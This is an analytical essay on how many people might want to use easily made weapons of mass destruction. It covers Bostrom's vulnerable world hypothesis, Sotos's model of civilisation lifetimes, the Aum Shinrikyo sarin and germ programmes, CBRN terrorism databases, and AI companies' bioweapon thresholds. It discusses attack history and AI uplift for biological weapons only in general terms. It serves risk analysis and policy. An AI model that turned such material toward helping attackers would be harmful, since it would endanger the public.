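Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found a way to make a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. In this scenario, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. Each person he told might tell others. A government could close the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would discover the method themselves. Nobody could rid the world of glass, metal and batteries. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, many cities are destroyed, others are abandoned, and the authorities execute people on the spot for having banned materials.

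Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

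- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

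The easy nukes argument depends on the third feature. One person with one bomb can destroy a city but not a civilisation, so Bostrom's argument requires hundreds of people who would each independently destroy a city. Far fewer would be enough if the weapon were a disease that could kill billions after a single release. In a case Bostrom calls "moderately easy bio-doom", five semi-skilled people could produce such a disease in a year, and he expects some group would do it within a few years.

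He says that the existence of hundreds of willing bombers "almost follows from the law of large numbers", given the plausible assumption that any randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting this kind of destruction. But the law implies only that the share of such people in a large population will be close to the underlying probability, and it doesn't determine what that probability is. A world of eight billion people would contain about 8,000 willing bombers if the probability were one in a million, but most likely none if it were one in 100 billion.

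Later in the paper, Bostrom says it is plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual and cannot be deterred. He cites no survey or crime statistics for this, and the closest he comes to evidence is a footnote about malicious hackers, who have been motivated by ideology, extortion and curiosity, and some of whom crippled city services in Atlanta in 2018. He concedes that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would hack a computer, so the comparison has the same weakness as Rees's comparison with virus writers.

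The conclusion of the easy nukes case would hold even if this figure were much too high, since a rate 20 times lower would still leave 400 bombers. The case also avoids one difficulty with the independence assumption, which is that specialists may be more or less murderous than everyone else. That difference would matter a great deal for a weapon that only trained biologists could make, but not for one that almost anyone could make.

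Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe state the conclusion more firmly in a 2021 Aeon article. In the passage that Mind Matters (2021) quotes, they write that a sufficiently easy tool of mass destruction is "virtually certain" to devastate civilisation, but they support this with much the same list of possible motives.

### The case for watching everyone

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", might reduce the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows whether a catastrophe would take one willing person, a hundred or many thousands, and he treats each tenfold range as roughly equally likely. If the residual contains 8,000 people, halving it would prevent only the catastrophes that need between 4,000 and 8,000 attackers, which on his assumption make up about 8 per cent of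 the risk.

This calculation considers only whether civilisation is devastated. If each attacker could destroy one city, halving the number of attackers would save about half the cities that would otherwise be destroyed, which would be a huge achievement even if civilisation still collapsed. Bostrom does think screening is useful while a technology is new and only certain laboratory specialists can use it. He notes that American institutions handling dangerous germs already have to assess whether their staff are suitable.

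He also rejects secrecy, control of materials and the threat of punishment as general solutions. Other people can rediscover a secret, the materials may be everywhere, and the residual by definition contains people whom punishment would not deter. That leaves preventive policing, which means catching people while they are still preparing an attack.

To show how far this might have to go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The Orwellian name is deliberate. The tag's cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to computers. If the software detects suspicious activity, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the feed and can send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of the world's annual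 output.

He also expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

Bostrom acknowledges that such powers could protect despots and suppress unpopular beliefs, and he gives no overall verdict on whether the world should build them. But he argues that waiting for a clear threat is risky, because a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. He therefore discusses building the system in advance and keeping it on standby, which he admits would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". The estimate of how many people would destroy the world matters most here, because if the true rate were one in 100 billion, everyone would be wearing a tag even though probably nobody alive had that motive.

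*The Bioethicist Who Cried "Synthetic Biology"* (2017) had already warned that predictions of bioterrorism can serve as a "bogeyman" to justify sweeping surveillance. It accepts that some people are bent on mass destruction, but disputes that easier and cheaper technology makes a catastrophe likely. It defines a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. An attack that killed a million people would be the deadliest terrorist attack ever, but would still fall far short of that threshold. Governments would then impose controls that made another attack much harder. A catastrophe would therefore have to come before any large but lesser attack, a sequence the article calls "possible, but not very likely".

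Bostrom's point about timing partly answers this objection. If instructions for an easy weapon spread online, many people might use them before any government could react. The objection is stronger for weapons that take months of laboratory work, because officials would have time to tighten controls between attacks.

### *E*, *P* and the lifetime of a civilisation

Sotos came to the subject through astronomy. The Drake equation estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy could communicate with one another, and one of its terms, *L*, is the average time a civilisation remains able to do so. Sotos wanted to know what would happen to *L* if biotechnology gave thousands or millions of individuals the power to end their civilisation.

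His *E* counts only those who can obtain such a weapon and also deliver it. For nuclear weapons he puts it at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though designs for a bomb are fairly well known. *P* is the chance that each of them uses the weapon in a given year. When *P* is small, the chance that somebody ends civilisation in any one year is roughly *E* × *P*. An event with a 1 per cent chance each year takes 100 years on average to happen, so the average lifetime is about one divided by the yearly chance. Sotos proves that it is always slightly less:

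*L* < 1 / (*E* × *P*)

Suppose a million people are able to end civilisation, and each has a one in 100 million chance per year of doing so. Then *E* × *P* is 1,000,000 × 0.00000001, or 0.01, and the average lifetime of a civilisation is at most 100 years. About 37 per cent of civilisations would survive for more than a century, but half would be gone within 69 years, and 5 per cent within about five. If the number of people able to end civilisation grew by 2 per cent a year, half would be gone within about 43 years.

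Sotos estimated *E* from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. He searched for papers from 2008 to 2015 indexed under "genetic techniques". After he removed letters, news items and the like, 585,004 papers remained, with 1,555,661 different author names. About 180,000 of those names appeared on five or more papers.

These figures measure how many people might be able to use a genetic technique for ending civilisation if someone discovered one. Sotos says the number who engineer artificial organisms today is "certainly far smaller". Authorship is also a rough guide to practical skill, because a statistician may appear on many genetics papers without being able to grow a virus, and a skilled technician may appear on none.

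He had no comparable data for *P*, so he tried values from one in a thousand to one in a billion. The table gives the upper limit on the average lifetime for each of his two author counts.

| Yearly chance that each person acts (*P*) | *E* = 180,000 | *E* = 1.56 million |
|---|---|---|
| one in a million | 5.6 years | 8 months |
| one in 10 million | 56 years | 6.4 years |
| one in 100 million | 560 years | 64 years |
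| one in a billion | 5,600 years | 640 years |

Switching from one author count to the other changes the answer about ninefold, while varying *P* across its range changes it a thousandfold. The answer therefore depends much more on *P*, which has no data behind it, than on the author count, which is based on data.

Sotos comes closest to defending a value of *P* when he imagines a million hospital workers who routinely write genetic treatments and package them in viruses for cancer patients. If those skills allowed them to end civilisation, keeping the risk to 1 per cent over ten years would require a *P* below one in a billion. He calls this "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature". He may be right, but the model requires a numerical estimate of that part of human nature, and a general appeal to human nature doesn't supply one.

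*P* also includes stupidity, ineptitude and unsafe design along with hatred and greed, so a laboratory leak would count. Sotos further assumes that the weapon never fails once triggered. If only one in a thousand attempts succeeded, the average lifetime in the worked example would rise from 100 years to 100,000.

Sotos gives two reasons to doubt that a civilisation would develop defences long before such times had passed. He argues that biology may allow a million different attacks, each needing its own defence, and that a vaccine is useless until people have detected the disease, made billions of doses and distributed them. These are good reasons to expect long periods of danger, but they concern ability and don't help to estimate *P*.

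He also describes his short lifetimes as a best case, arguing that any spread around the average value of *P* would shorten them further. That is true if *P* differs from person to person, since one person who is certain to act outweighs any number who never would, but not if everyone shares the same *P* and we are unsure what it is. Suppose a million people are able to act, and *P* is equally likely to be one in 10 million or zero. The average is one in 20 million, which would give a civilisation less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a century. But there is an even chance that *P* is zero and nobody ever acts, so the chance of lasting a century is at least 50 per cent. Someone who seriously doubts that anybody would act should therefore be considerably more hopeful than the formula suggests.

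### Who would press the button?

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) starts from the opposite intuition: "All else being equal, not many people would prefer to destroy the world." Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, points out that even greedy companies and reckless scientists need a world in which to enjoy their profits or tenure. He concludes that anyone who does destroy the Earth will probably do it by mistake.

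Yudkowsky's remark is compatible with Sotos's model, which counts mistakes, and with Bostrom's residual, because "not many people" could still mean 8,000. But Yudkowsky offers it as common sense, with no more evidence than Bostrom gives for the residual.

The biases he describes next could distort the estimate in either direction. People tend to overestimate the chance that every step of a detailed story will come true, which makes the story of a bitter biologist in his garage too convincing. They also underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen, so they may underestimate the danger from a million able people. If seven independent events each have a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 52 per cent, which is higher than most people guess.

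In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016), a critic of Pinker's chapter on existential threats, imagines a world where every citizen has a doomsday button and asks who would press it. To want human extinction, a person must be willing to die and also want everyone else dead. This rules out most governments and most political terrorists, whose aims require their own people to survive. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity (Torres, 2016, *Who would destroy the world?*).

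The classification has five types:

- superintelligent machines;
- "idiosyncratic actors", who have a private grievance or delusion;
- ecoterrorists, who might want to save the biosphere from humanity;
- religious terrorists, especially those who believe that the world must end before God can save it;
- rogue states, which are more likely to ruin civilisation by trying to dominate it than to seek extinction.

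Torres also mentions negative utilitarians, who hold that the aim of morality is to minimise suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart observed in 1958 that this view seems to recommend painlessly destroying the human race, since people who do not exist cannot suffer. But Torres names no negative utilitarian who has attacked anyone.

Torres considers the idiosyncratic actors especially worrying because they are probably the most numerous. The main examples are Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, who murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999 and had planted bombs that could have killed hundreds more. Torres thinks they would have pressed the button as the ultimate revenge on people who had bullied them. They wanted many deaths and were ready to die, but if they wanted to show others who was in charge, as Torres also suggests, they needed survivors. Making a weapon, unlike pressing a button,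 also takes months, during which a person may calm down or get caught. Even someone who guessed correctly how many people would press the button would therefore know little about how many would make a weapon.

Torres found no notable group that wanted both to die and to kill everyone else. This is some evidence that wanting extinction is rare, at least among people who would need others to share that wish. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's and Sotos's models, because neither requires the attacker to want extinction. Kaczynski, for example, wanted to bring down technological civilisation without exterminating humanity, and a civilisation without technology would be silent in Sotos's sense. Torres (2023) later separated aims from motives in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* and listed four aims: killing much of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic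 war and causing extinction. The list makes it easier to see whom each model should count, but it gives no numbers.

Counting people who have talked about killing everyone would not supply the numbers either. The philosopher Simon Knutsson pointed out that one such list leaves out those who have kept quiet. The list presumably also includes many who would never act on what they said.

The world could also be destroyed by accident, without anyone intending it. Torres imagines 500 people who each have a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing the button by mistake, which makes it 99 per cent likely that at least one of them will do so within the decade. In Sotos's terms, *E* is 500, *P* is about one in a thousand, and the average lifetime is about two years. The 1 per cent is invented, but the example shows how a small group of well-meaning people could be more dangerous than a large population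 with very few murderers in it.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that writers on catastrophic risk assert probabilities without the evidence to support them. He criticizes Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100 at one in 30. Thorstad points out that a small probability can be one in a hundred thousand, one in ten billion, or far less. He thinks most events pose an existential risk no larger than one in ten billion, so Ord needs to give a solid argument for his much higher figures.

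Most of Thorstad's criticism concerns people's ability to cause such destruction. Ord asks what will happen once so many people can create a global pandemic that a murderous cult is among them. Thorstad answers that "questions are not arguments" and that, even if such cults exist, Ord still has to show that biotechnology will let them cause a catastrophe. He also points to a thousand-page report that the American government commissioned on experiments that make germs more dangerous. The largest death toll it modelled was 80 million, which is far short of extinction and well below Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity.

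The same objection applies to *P*. One in a million, one in a billion and one in a trillion all sound negligible, so a reader can easily accept whichever a writer proposes. But with a million able people, they give average lifetimes of one year, 1,000 years and a million years.

Experience cannot soon show what share of people would try to destroy civilisation. If 180,000 people had spent ten years able to do so and none had tried, that record would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one in 600,000 people per year. Rates of one in a million, one in a billion and Thorstad's much smaller figures would all remain possible, and the record would not support Thorstad's figures over the others.

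Neither modeller claims to have measured the rate. Sotos leaves *P* as a variable, so a sceptic can put in a lower value and get a longer lifetime. Bostrom says that his main purpose is to supply concepts and that they need further analysis before anyone can use them to settle any policy. These are fair defences of the models, but they don't provide the evidence Thorstad asks for.

Another reply, from one of Thorstad's readers, was that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it was in 2023, and that nobody can have empirical evidence of that yet. This is a good reason not to estimate the future value of *E* from today's amateurs. It doesn't justify guessing *P*, though, because people who want to kill on a huge scale already exist, and researchers can study what they have tried to do.

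## Aum Shinrikyo and the record of attempts at mass killing

The best documented of these people belonged to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The movement had also run the most extensive biological weapons programme yet discovered in any private group. Much of what outsiders know about that programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study that Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led for a Washington think tank. His team interviewed and wrote to former leaders, some of whom were on death row.

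### From yoga to mass murder

Shoko Asahara, a partially sighted acupuncturist, started a yoga and meditation group in Tokyo in 1984 with 15 followers. By 1995 it had perhaps 10,000 members in Japan, about 1,100 of whom had left their families to live in its communes, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. ICT's *The Anti-Semitism of Japan's Aum Shinrikyo* gives estimates of its assets ranging from $300 million to $1 billion. The money came from new members' savings, tax-exempt businesses that members staffed, fraud and extortion. The recruits included doctors, lawyers and scientists, many from elite universities.

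Most had joined Aum to find enlightenment and help save the world. Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, describes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* how Asahara's teaching changed. As early as 1985, he predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive, and finally that they should hasten it.

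The killing began before that last change. In autumn 1988 a follower died during exercises that Asahara had ordered, and the leaders secretly burned the body. According to Fair Observer, they feared that news of the death would make Asahara look like a danger to his disciples and threaten the movement's legal status. When a disciple who had helped with the cover-up decided to leave and talk, Asahara ordered his murder. He justified it by redefining *poa*, a Buddhist idea about guiding the spirits of the dead to a better rebirth. In his version, killing a man could save him from the bad karma he would otherwise build up. In November 1989, followers murdered a lawyer who was investigating the movement, along with his wife and baby son. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor who took part, said he had felt elated to be chosen.

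In February 1990 Asahara and other members stood for parliament. All of them lost badly, and the press mocked them. Asahara blamed a conspiracy, and by April he was teaching that the world needed mass destruction to purify it.

| Period | What Asahara taught | What the movement did |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 to mid-1988 | Catastrophe is coming, but Aum can prevent it | Taught yoga and meditation, opened a commune |
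| Late 1988 to 1989 | Killing people can save them from bad karma | Hid a death, murdered a defector and a lawyer's family |
| Spring 1990 | Only Aum's followers will be saved, and mass destruction is necessary | Built weapons laboratories, tried to poison people in Tokyo |
| 1993 to 1995 | The final war will come in 1999, then 1997, then 1995 | Made sarin, attacked Matsumoto and Tokyo |

The belief in a coming catastrophe was about five years older than the weapons programme, but the wish to cause one arose at almost the same time as the programme. There is no sign that being able to kill made Asahara want to. In early 1990 he had no weapon of mass destruction, and no new technology had just come within his reach. The humiliation of the election changed his aims, and he set his scientists to work. In that respect the case fits the independence assumption.

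After Aum's chemists made sarin in 1993, Asahara brought it into his sermons and followers sang songs praising it, so having the weapon affected what members believed. The scientists had trained before they joined and came to accept mass murder only afterwards, so a survey of Japanese science graduates in 1985 would not have identified any of them as willing to commit it. Bleek thinks that each crime lowered their inhibitions about the next and made it harder to leave, because they could now go to prison.

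Aum members' willingness to help with mass murder could also fall. After the subway attack, 80 to 90 per cent of members left and several senior figures confessed. The share of people in this small movement who would help rose and then fell in under ten years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the supply of such people is fixed.

### Germs, sarin and a police raid

In 1990 Aum members released what they hoped was botulinum toxin near the parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport, two American naval bases and the headquarters of a rival religion. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice. In 1993 the movement tried again, adding anthrax, and harmed no one. Bleek's best explanation is that it never obtained a germ or toxin that could kill, though he thinks it would probably have failed at a later stage anyway.

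The man in charge had done doctoral work in virology but lacked practical experience with bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when he presented the study, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Asahara had another theory, that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

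Aum was better at keeping its weapons programme secret than at the science. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks. Other members staffed the production sites, often without knowing what the sites were for, and even some senior members apparently did not know the extent of the programme. Neighbours of one Aum building complained of a foul smell in 1993, and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

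Sarin was the first of Aum's weapons to kill people in large numbers. On 27 June 1994 members released it in Matsumoto, killing seven people and injuring more than 500. Their targets were judges hearing a case involving the movement. On 18 March 1995 Asahara learned that the police were about to raid Aum's premises, and he ordered his followers to prepare sarin for Tokyo. They attacked two days later, striking a station next to police headquarters. Asahara may have meant the attack to open the final war, but the World Religions and Spirituality Project considers it more likely that he wanted to disrupt the police. The raids went ahead on 22 March.

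Both deadly attacks therefore had a practical purpose, although the weapon killed whoever was nearby. The failed germ attacks are better evidence that Asahara wanted mass death, because he meant them partly to punish the public for rejecting him. Even then, he wanted his own followers to be safe. In 1990, the movement dismantled its weapons facilities because it feared a raid after the arrest of three leaders over a land purchase. By June 1994, it had a shadow government of 22 ministries with Asahara as "sacred ruler". Because he planned to rule after the attacks and his movement dismantled its facilities when it feared the police, Asahara does not quite belong to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, whose members accept great personal sacrifice.

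Aum chose the weapons that sounded deadliest, as the take-up assumption predicts. Its leaders looked into earthquake machines, plasma guns and giant mirrors in space. They also bought assault rifles and tried to manufacture their own. Asahara's preference for exotic weapons probably saved lives. The sarin attacks on Matsumoto and Tokyo killed 20 people in total, and the Oklahoma City truck bomb killed more than eight times as many a month after the Tokyo attack.

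### Jenkins's dictum

Aum seemed to disprove the best-known rule in the study of terrorism. Brian Jenkins, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, had written in 1975, when considering whether terrorists would use nuclear weapons, that they "want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (Jenkins, 1975) argued that the attraction of nuclear weapons lay in the fear and publicity that the word "nuclear" would bring, which a hoax could also produce. *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue* (Jenkins, 1976) added that mass casualties would not serve terrorists' goals and could turn the population against them. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that Jenkins still held this view and extended it to chemical and biological weapons.

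The rule has the same basis as Friedman's claim that real terrorists limit their violence because they have a specific aim. Both apply to groups that need supporters and have little relevance to a man who has none.

Bruce Hoffman, who had worked with Jenkins at RAND, challenged the rule in the 1990s. According to Miller's *Catastrophe Update*, Hoffman pointed to the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and the Tokyo attack as signs of a new terrorism that had religious aims and killed far more people. Jenkins himself revised the rule after 11 September 2001. Many of today's terrorists, he wrote in *The New Age of Terrorism* (2006), "want a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead". The worst attacks killed tens of people in the 1970s, hundreds in the 1980s and thousands in 2001.

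Jenkins's explanation is mostly about motive. Earlier terrorists held back because of their own morality and self-image, and because they wanted to keep their groups together and avoid a crackdown. Squeamish members dropped out during long, brutal conflicts. Terrorism became so common that it took more deaths to make headlines, and ethnic hatred and religious fanaticism replaced political programmes. If Jenkins is right, fighting increases the number of people willing to kill on a large scale, so the figure for one decade doesn't reliably predict the figure for the next.

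Jenkins observed that even the most fanatical jihadists still showed some restraint, arguing about whether they could accept Muslim casualties and whether beheadings did their cause more harm than good. He also criticised the habit, which had spread among analysts since 2001, of finding a weakness in society and then inventing a terrorist to exploit it. He wrote that such a scenario is treated in turn as "possible, probable, inevitable, and imminent". Much of the writing on superempowered individuals has the same fault, because the writers start with a technology and then imagine an attacker who would use it.

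Jenkins had changed his mind more about what terrorists want than about what they can do. In 2008 he called nuclear terrorism a "long-shot possibility". In *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat* (Jenkins and Lauder, 2016) he argued that the danger was overblown, while John Lauder, a former CIA official, argued that it was growing.

After the Tokyo attack, Aum became the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism for security services, Reader (2012) wrote in *Globally Aum*. Several public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with such weapons within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), which revisited those forecasts about 25 years later.

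### What the databases contain

Researchers at START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, have compiled a database of incidents in which private actors sought or used CBRN weapons. NDU Press (2018) counted 517 cases in it since 1990. Of these, 400 involved chemical agents, 107 biological, 55 radiological and 18 nuclear, and some involved more than one kind. None was clearly an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. In the cases that came closest, either the attackers' intentions or the number of casualties was in doubt.

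Gary Ackerman and Lauren Pinson used an earlier version of the database to study people who acted alone or in small cells without ties to a larger group, the perpetrators most like a superempowered individual. START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*, a summary of a talk by Pinson, reports that such people made up 14 per cent of the perpetrators in 458 cases between 1990 and 2011, or about 64 cases in 22 years if each counts once. About 51 per cent of their cases ended in an attack, compared with 42 per cent for formal organisations. They were the only ones to carry out radiological attacks, and none of them used a nuclear weapon.

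Lone actors probably complete a higher share of their attacks because their plans are simpler and so easier to carry out. *An Army of One* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2014) found that their plots were cruder, smaller and less frequent than those of organisations, and that they largely fitted their ambitions to their abilities.

Lone actors and formal groups also had different motives. Organisations with a religious ideology were behind 56 per cent of the formal groups' cases, but only 14 to 18 per cent of the lone actors' attacks had a religious motive. Ackerman and Pinson write that lone actors had more "narrow or solipsistic drivers", meaning private or single-issue concerns. Pinson concluded that lone actors "hardly demonstrate the behavior of the super-empowered individual of our nightmares", though she warned the police not to ignore them.

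The counts need some care because they mix people who wanted to kill thousands with people who wanted to poison a few. NDU Press writes that many of the 517 cases were probably attempts at mass destruction, but it does not say how many. The counts can also lump rebel armies together with terrorists. START's *Global CBRN Data Suite and Portal* (2025) calls this counterproductive, because insurgents have used chemical weapons on the battlefield repeatedly and with growing skill. Databases also miss attacks that nobody detected. Aum's germ attacks went unnoticed until its members confessed to other crimes, and they might be missing from the record if the movement had broken up at the end of 1993.

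### Who would want everyone dead?

Aum's followers expected to survive the apocalypse, so even they did not want to exterminate humanity. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman look for people who might, or who would at least want to bring down civilisation. They begin with individuals and argue, much as Bostrom does, that among eight billion people at least a handful will almost certainly want to end the world. For example, severe depression could turn into hatred of everyone, or a delusion could include an order to kill. As with Bostrom's version, nobody can infer the number of such people from the size of the population.

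They find more comfort in the fact that, for now, a group would have a much better chance than one person of doing such a thing. The members of a group usually have to share its aim, and the ordinary routes into terrorism, such as family loyalty, romance or thrill-seeking, would rarely lead anyone to accept the death of humanity. That leaves ideology, and they think three kinds could plausibly do it:

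- Cathartic utopianism is the belief that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can replace it. Aum is the main example. Most people with such beliefs are content to wait for God or fate to do the destroying.
- Extreme environmentalism holds that humanity, or at least civilisation, must go so that the rest of nature can flourish. RISE, the Chicago group of the 1970s, belongs here, but it planned to repopulate the Earth and so could not use any method that left the planet uninhabitable.
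- Strong negative utilitarianism would end human life in order to end suffering. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted it.

The examples show that people can hold such beliefs without attacking anyone. Heaven's Gate, which Kallenborn and Ackerman list under the first heading, was an American group whose members killed themselves in 1997 but harmed no one else. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola, a fisherman and writer, said he would sacrifice himself at the press of a button "if it meant millions of people would die", but he never killed anyone.

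Aum is a partial exception to the argument about groups, which is otherwise sound. Around a dozen people understood and carried out the attacks, while many others supplied money and labour without knowing the purpose. A leader may therefore need far fewer knowing accomplices than the size of his organisation suggests. If machines could do the work of the unwitting helpers, he might need fewer still.

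Kallenborn and Ackerman also describe people who could endanger humanity without wanting to. Environmentalists might sabotage a climate-cooling project they thought harmful, or a large attack might provoke a government into removing the safeguards from a dangerous technology. Such acts would take much less skill than engineering a plague, but would lead to disaster only under very particular circumstances. Overall, they judge the likelihood of terrorists causing such harm "extremely low", at least in the near to medium term.

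### Two readings of the record

Writers have used Aum to argue both sides of the debate over this danger for decades. *CBRN Annotated Bib*, a guide to the earlier literature, notes that people who discount the danger cite the movement's difficulties despite its resources, while people who fear the danger also cite the movement. The whole record of attempts can be read in two ways as well. Few attackers may have come near to mass killing because few want it, or because the weapons are so hard to make that many more who would want it never try.

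The terrorism analyst Peter Bergen takes the second view in CTC Sentinel (2026), arguing that terrorists failed because "the barriers to entry were so high". His best evidence comes from Iraq and Syria. In 2006 and 2007 al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs, but according to the CIA officer who led the hunt for the bombers, the blasts killed people and the gas did not. Its successor, Islamic State, had some 30,000 fighters and at one point controlled more people than live in New York City, but it used mustard gas only at low concentrations. Both groups were willing to kill large numbers of people, but their lack of ability limited them.

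Bergen also notes that terrorists prefer methods that work. Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot 49 people dead in an Orlando nightclub in 2016. That was about ten times the number killed by the anthrax that Ivins, a leading specialist, allegedly mailed. Someone who owns a rifle and wants to kill as many people as possible would be foolish to spend years on a biological weapon he will probably never produce. But choosing the rifle does not show that he would reject a biological weapon if it were easy to make.

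The number of cases cannot show how many people wanted to cause mass death, because the database would look the same whether or not difficulty deterred most of them. Suppose six of the roughly 64 cases involving lone actors and small cells came from people who truly wanted mass death. If difficulty deterred nobody, there were six such people in the world over 22 years. If it deterred 99 out of every 100, there were 600, or about 27 a year.

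Difficulty did not stop hundreds of people and groups from trying to get CBRN weapons, and the lone actors among them mostly had narrow aims. Pinker's point that easy attacks are rare also carries weight, because difficulty cannot explain restraint among people who already have a car or a gun. For individuals, then, a shortage of motive probably explains most of the record. But Ackerman and Pinson found that lone actors fit their ambitions to their abilities, so a person who plans a small poisoning when that is all he can manage might plan something larger with better means.

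The second reading is stronger for violent organisations. Aum, al-Qaeda in Iraq and Islamic State all kept trying after failures. Such groups have been few, but each had people, money and a cause, and Bergen expects AI and synthetic biology to lower the barriers that stopped them. Many of their recruits could probably use such tools. Bergen and a colleague studied 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks against Western targets and found that more than half had been to university, as had everyone who masterminded the attacks.

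Aum spent four years on failed attacks before its sarin killed anyone, and it had communes, factories and a guru to keep its members working. Few people who want mass death could keep going that long alone. An easier weapon would matter most for those who now give up early. The databases contain almost nothing about them because they stop before doing anything police or researchers could record.

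## How AI safety frameworks, laws and trials describe the attacker

Some people who now give up on making a biological weapon might get further with help from a patient expert. AI companies fear that their models could provide that help, and they plan for this in safety frameworks, published rules that link dangerous model abilities to required safeguards. The frameworks describe the attacker's education and resources but contain almost nothing about his motives, although an influential early report on AI misuse did discuss them.

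### From the 2018 report to the Senate

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues expected AI to make attacks cheaper by doing work that had required human labour and expertise. More people could then carry out attacks, more often and against more targets. One example was the fraudulent e-mail tailored to a single victim, which takes a lot of research to write by hand. They wrote mostly about hacking, drones and propaganda, not disease.

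They also argued that AI could make people more willing to attack. Someone who kills with an autonomous weapon does not have to be at the scene or look at his victim, and he may be harder for the police to identify. If that is right, the independence assumption fails, because the tool that gives a person the ability to attack also removes some of his reasons for holding back. The argument is plausible for assassination but weaker for biological weapons, since someone who releases a disease would never see most of his victims anyway.

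Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was a co-author. On 25 July 2023, by then the head of Anthropic, he testified to a Senate subcommittee that AI could help "otherwise unskilled malevolent actors" develop biological weapons, in the words of Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). He said that some steps in making such weapons required knowledge that nobody could find on Google or in textbooks, and that AI tools could already supply part of it. Extrapolating two or three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that they would supply all of it, enabling many more people to carry out large-scale attacks.

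Those three years ended in July 2026. The next month, according to a news report on Webull, Anthropic said it was acting as though its models could significantly help people make or obtain chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was taking a precaution and had not established that they could, but this suggests that Amodei's forecast about ability was not far off. He did not forecast how many people would want to use such help.

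### Novices, experts and well-resourced teams

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first concerns known weapons and people with roughly an undergraduate science degree. The second concerns new weapons and a team that has millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates, but that would have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists without AI help. Anthropic (2026) had revised the second threshold in May to better match the threat it had in mind.

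OpenAI draws a similar line between novices and experts in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It describes its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In the newer framework, a model reaches the middle tier if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches the top tier if it helps an expert develop a new threat, or if it can do all the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention, in which case the attacker needs hardly any skill.

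Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) defines misuse as "threat actors" using a model's critical capabilities to cause harm. For CBRN attacks, it sets one level for "significant" harm and a higher one for "severe" harm. Both levels concern help to "low- to medium-resourced actors", according to the blog post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

| Threshold | Attacker | Harm in view |
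|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, new weapons | "a well-resourced team" | comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, middle tier | "novice actors" | more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| OpenAI, top tier | "an expert", or a model working without human intervention | the same |
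| Google, critical level | "low- to medium-resourced actors" | "severe" harm |

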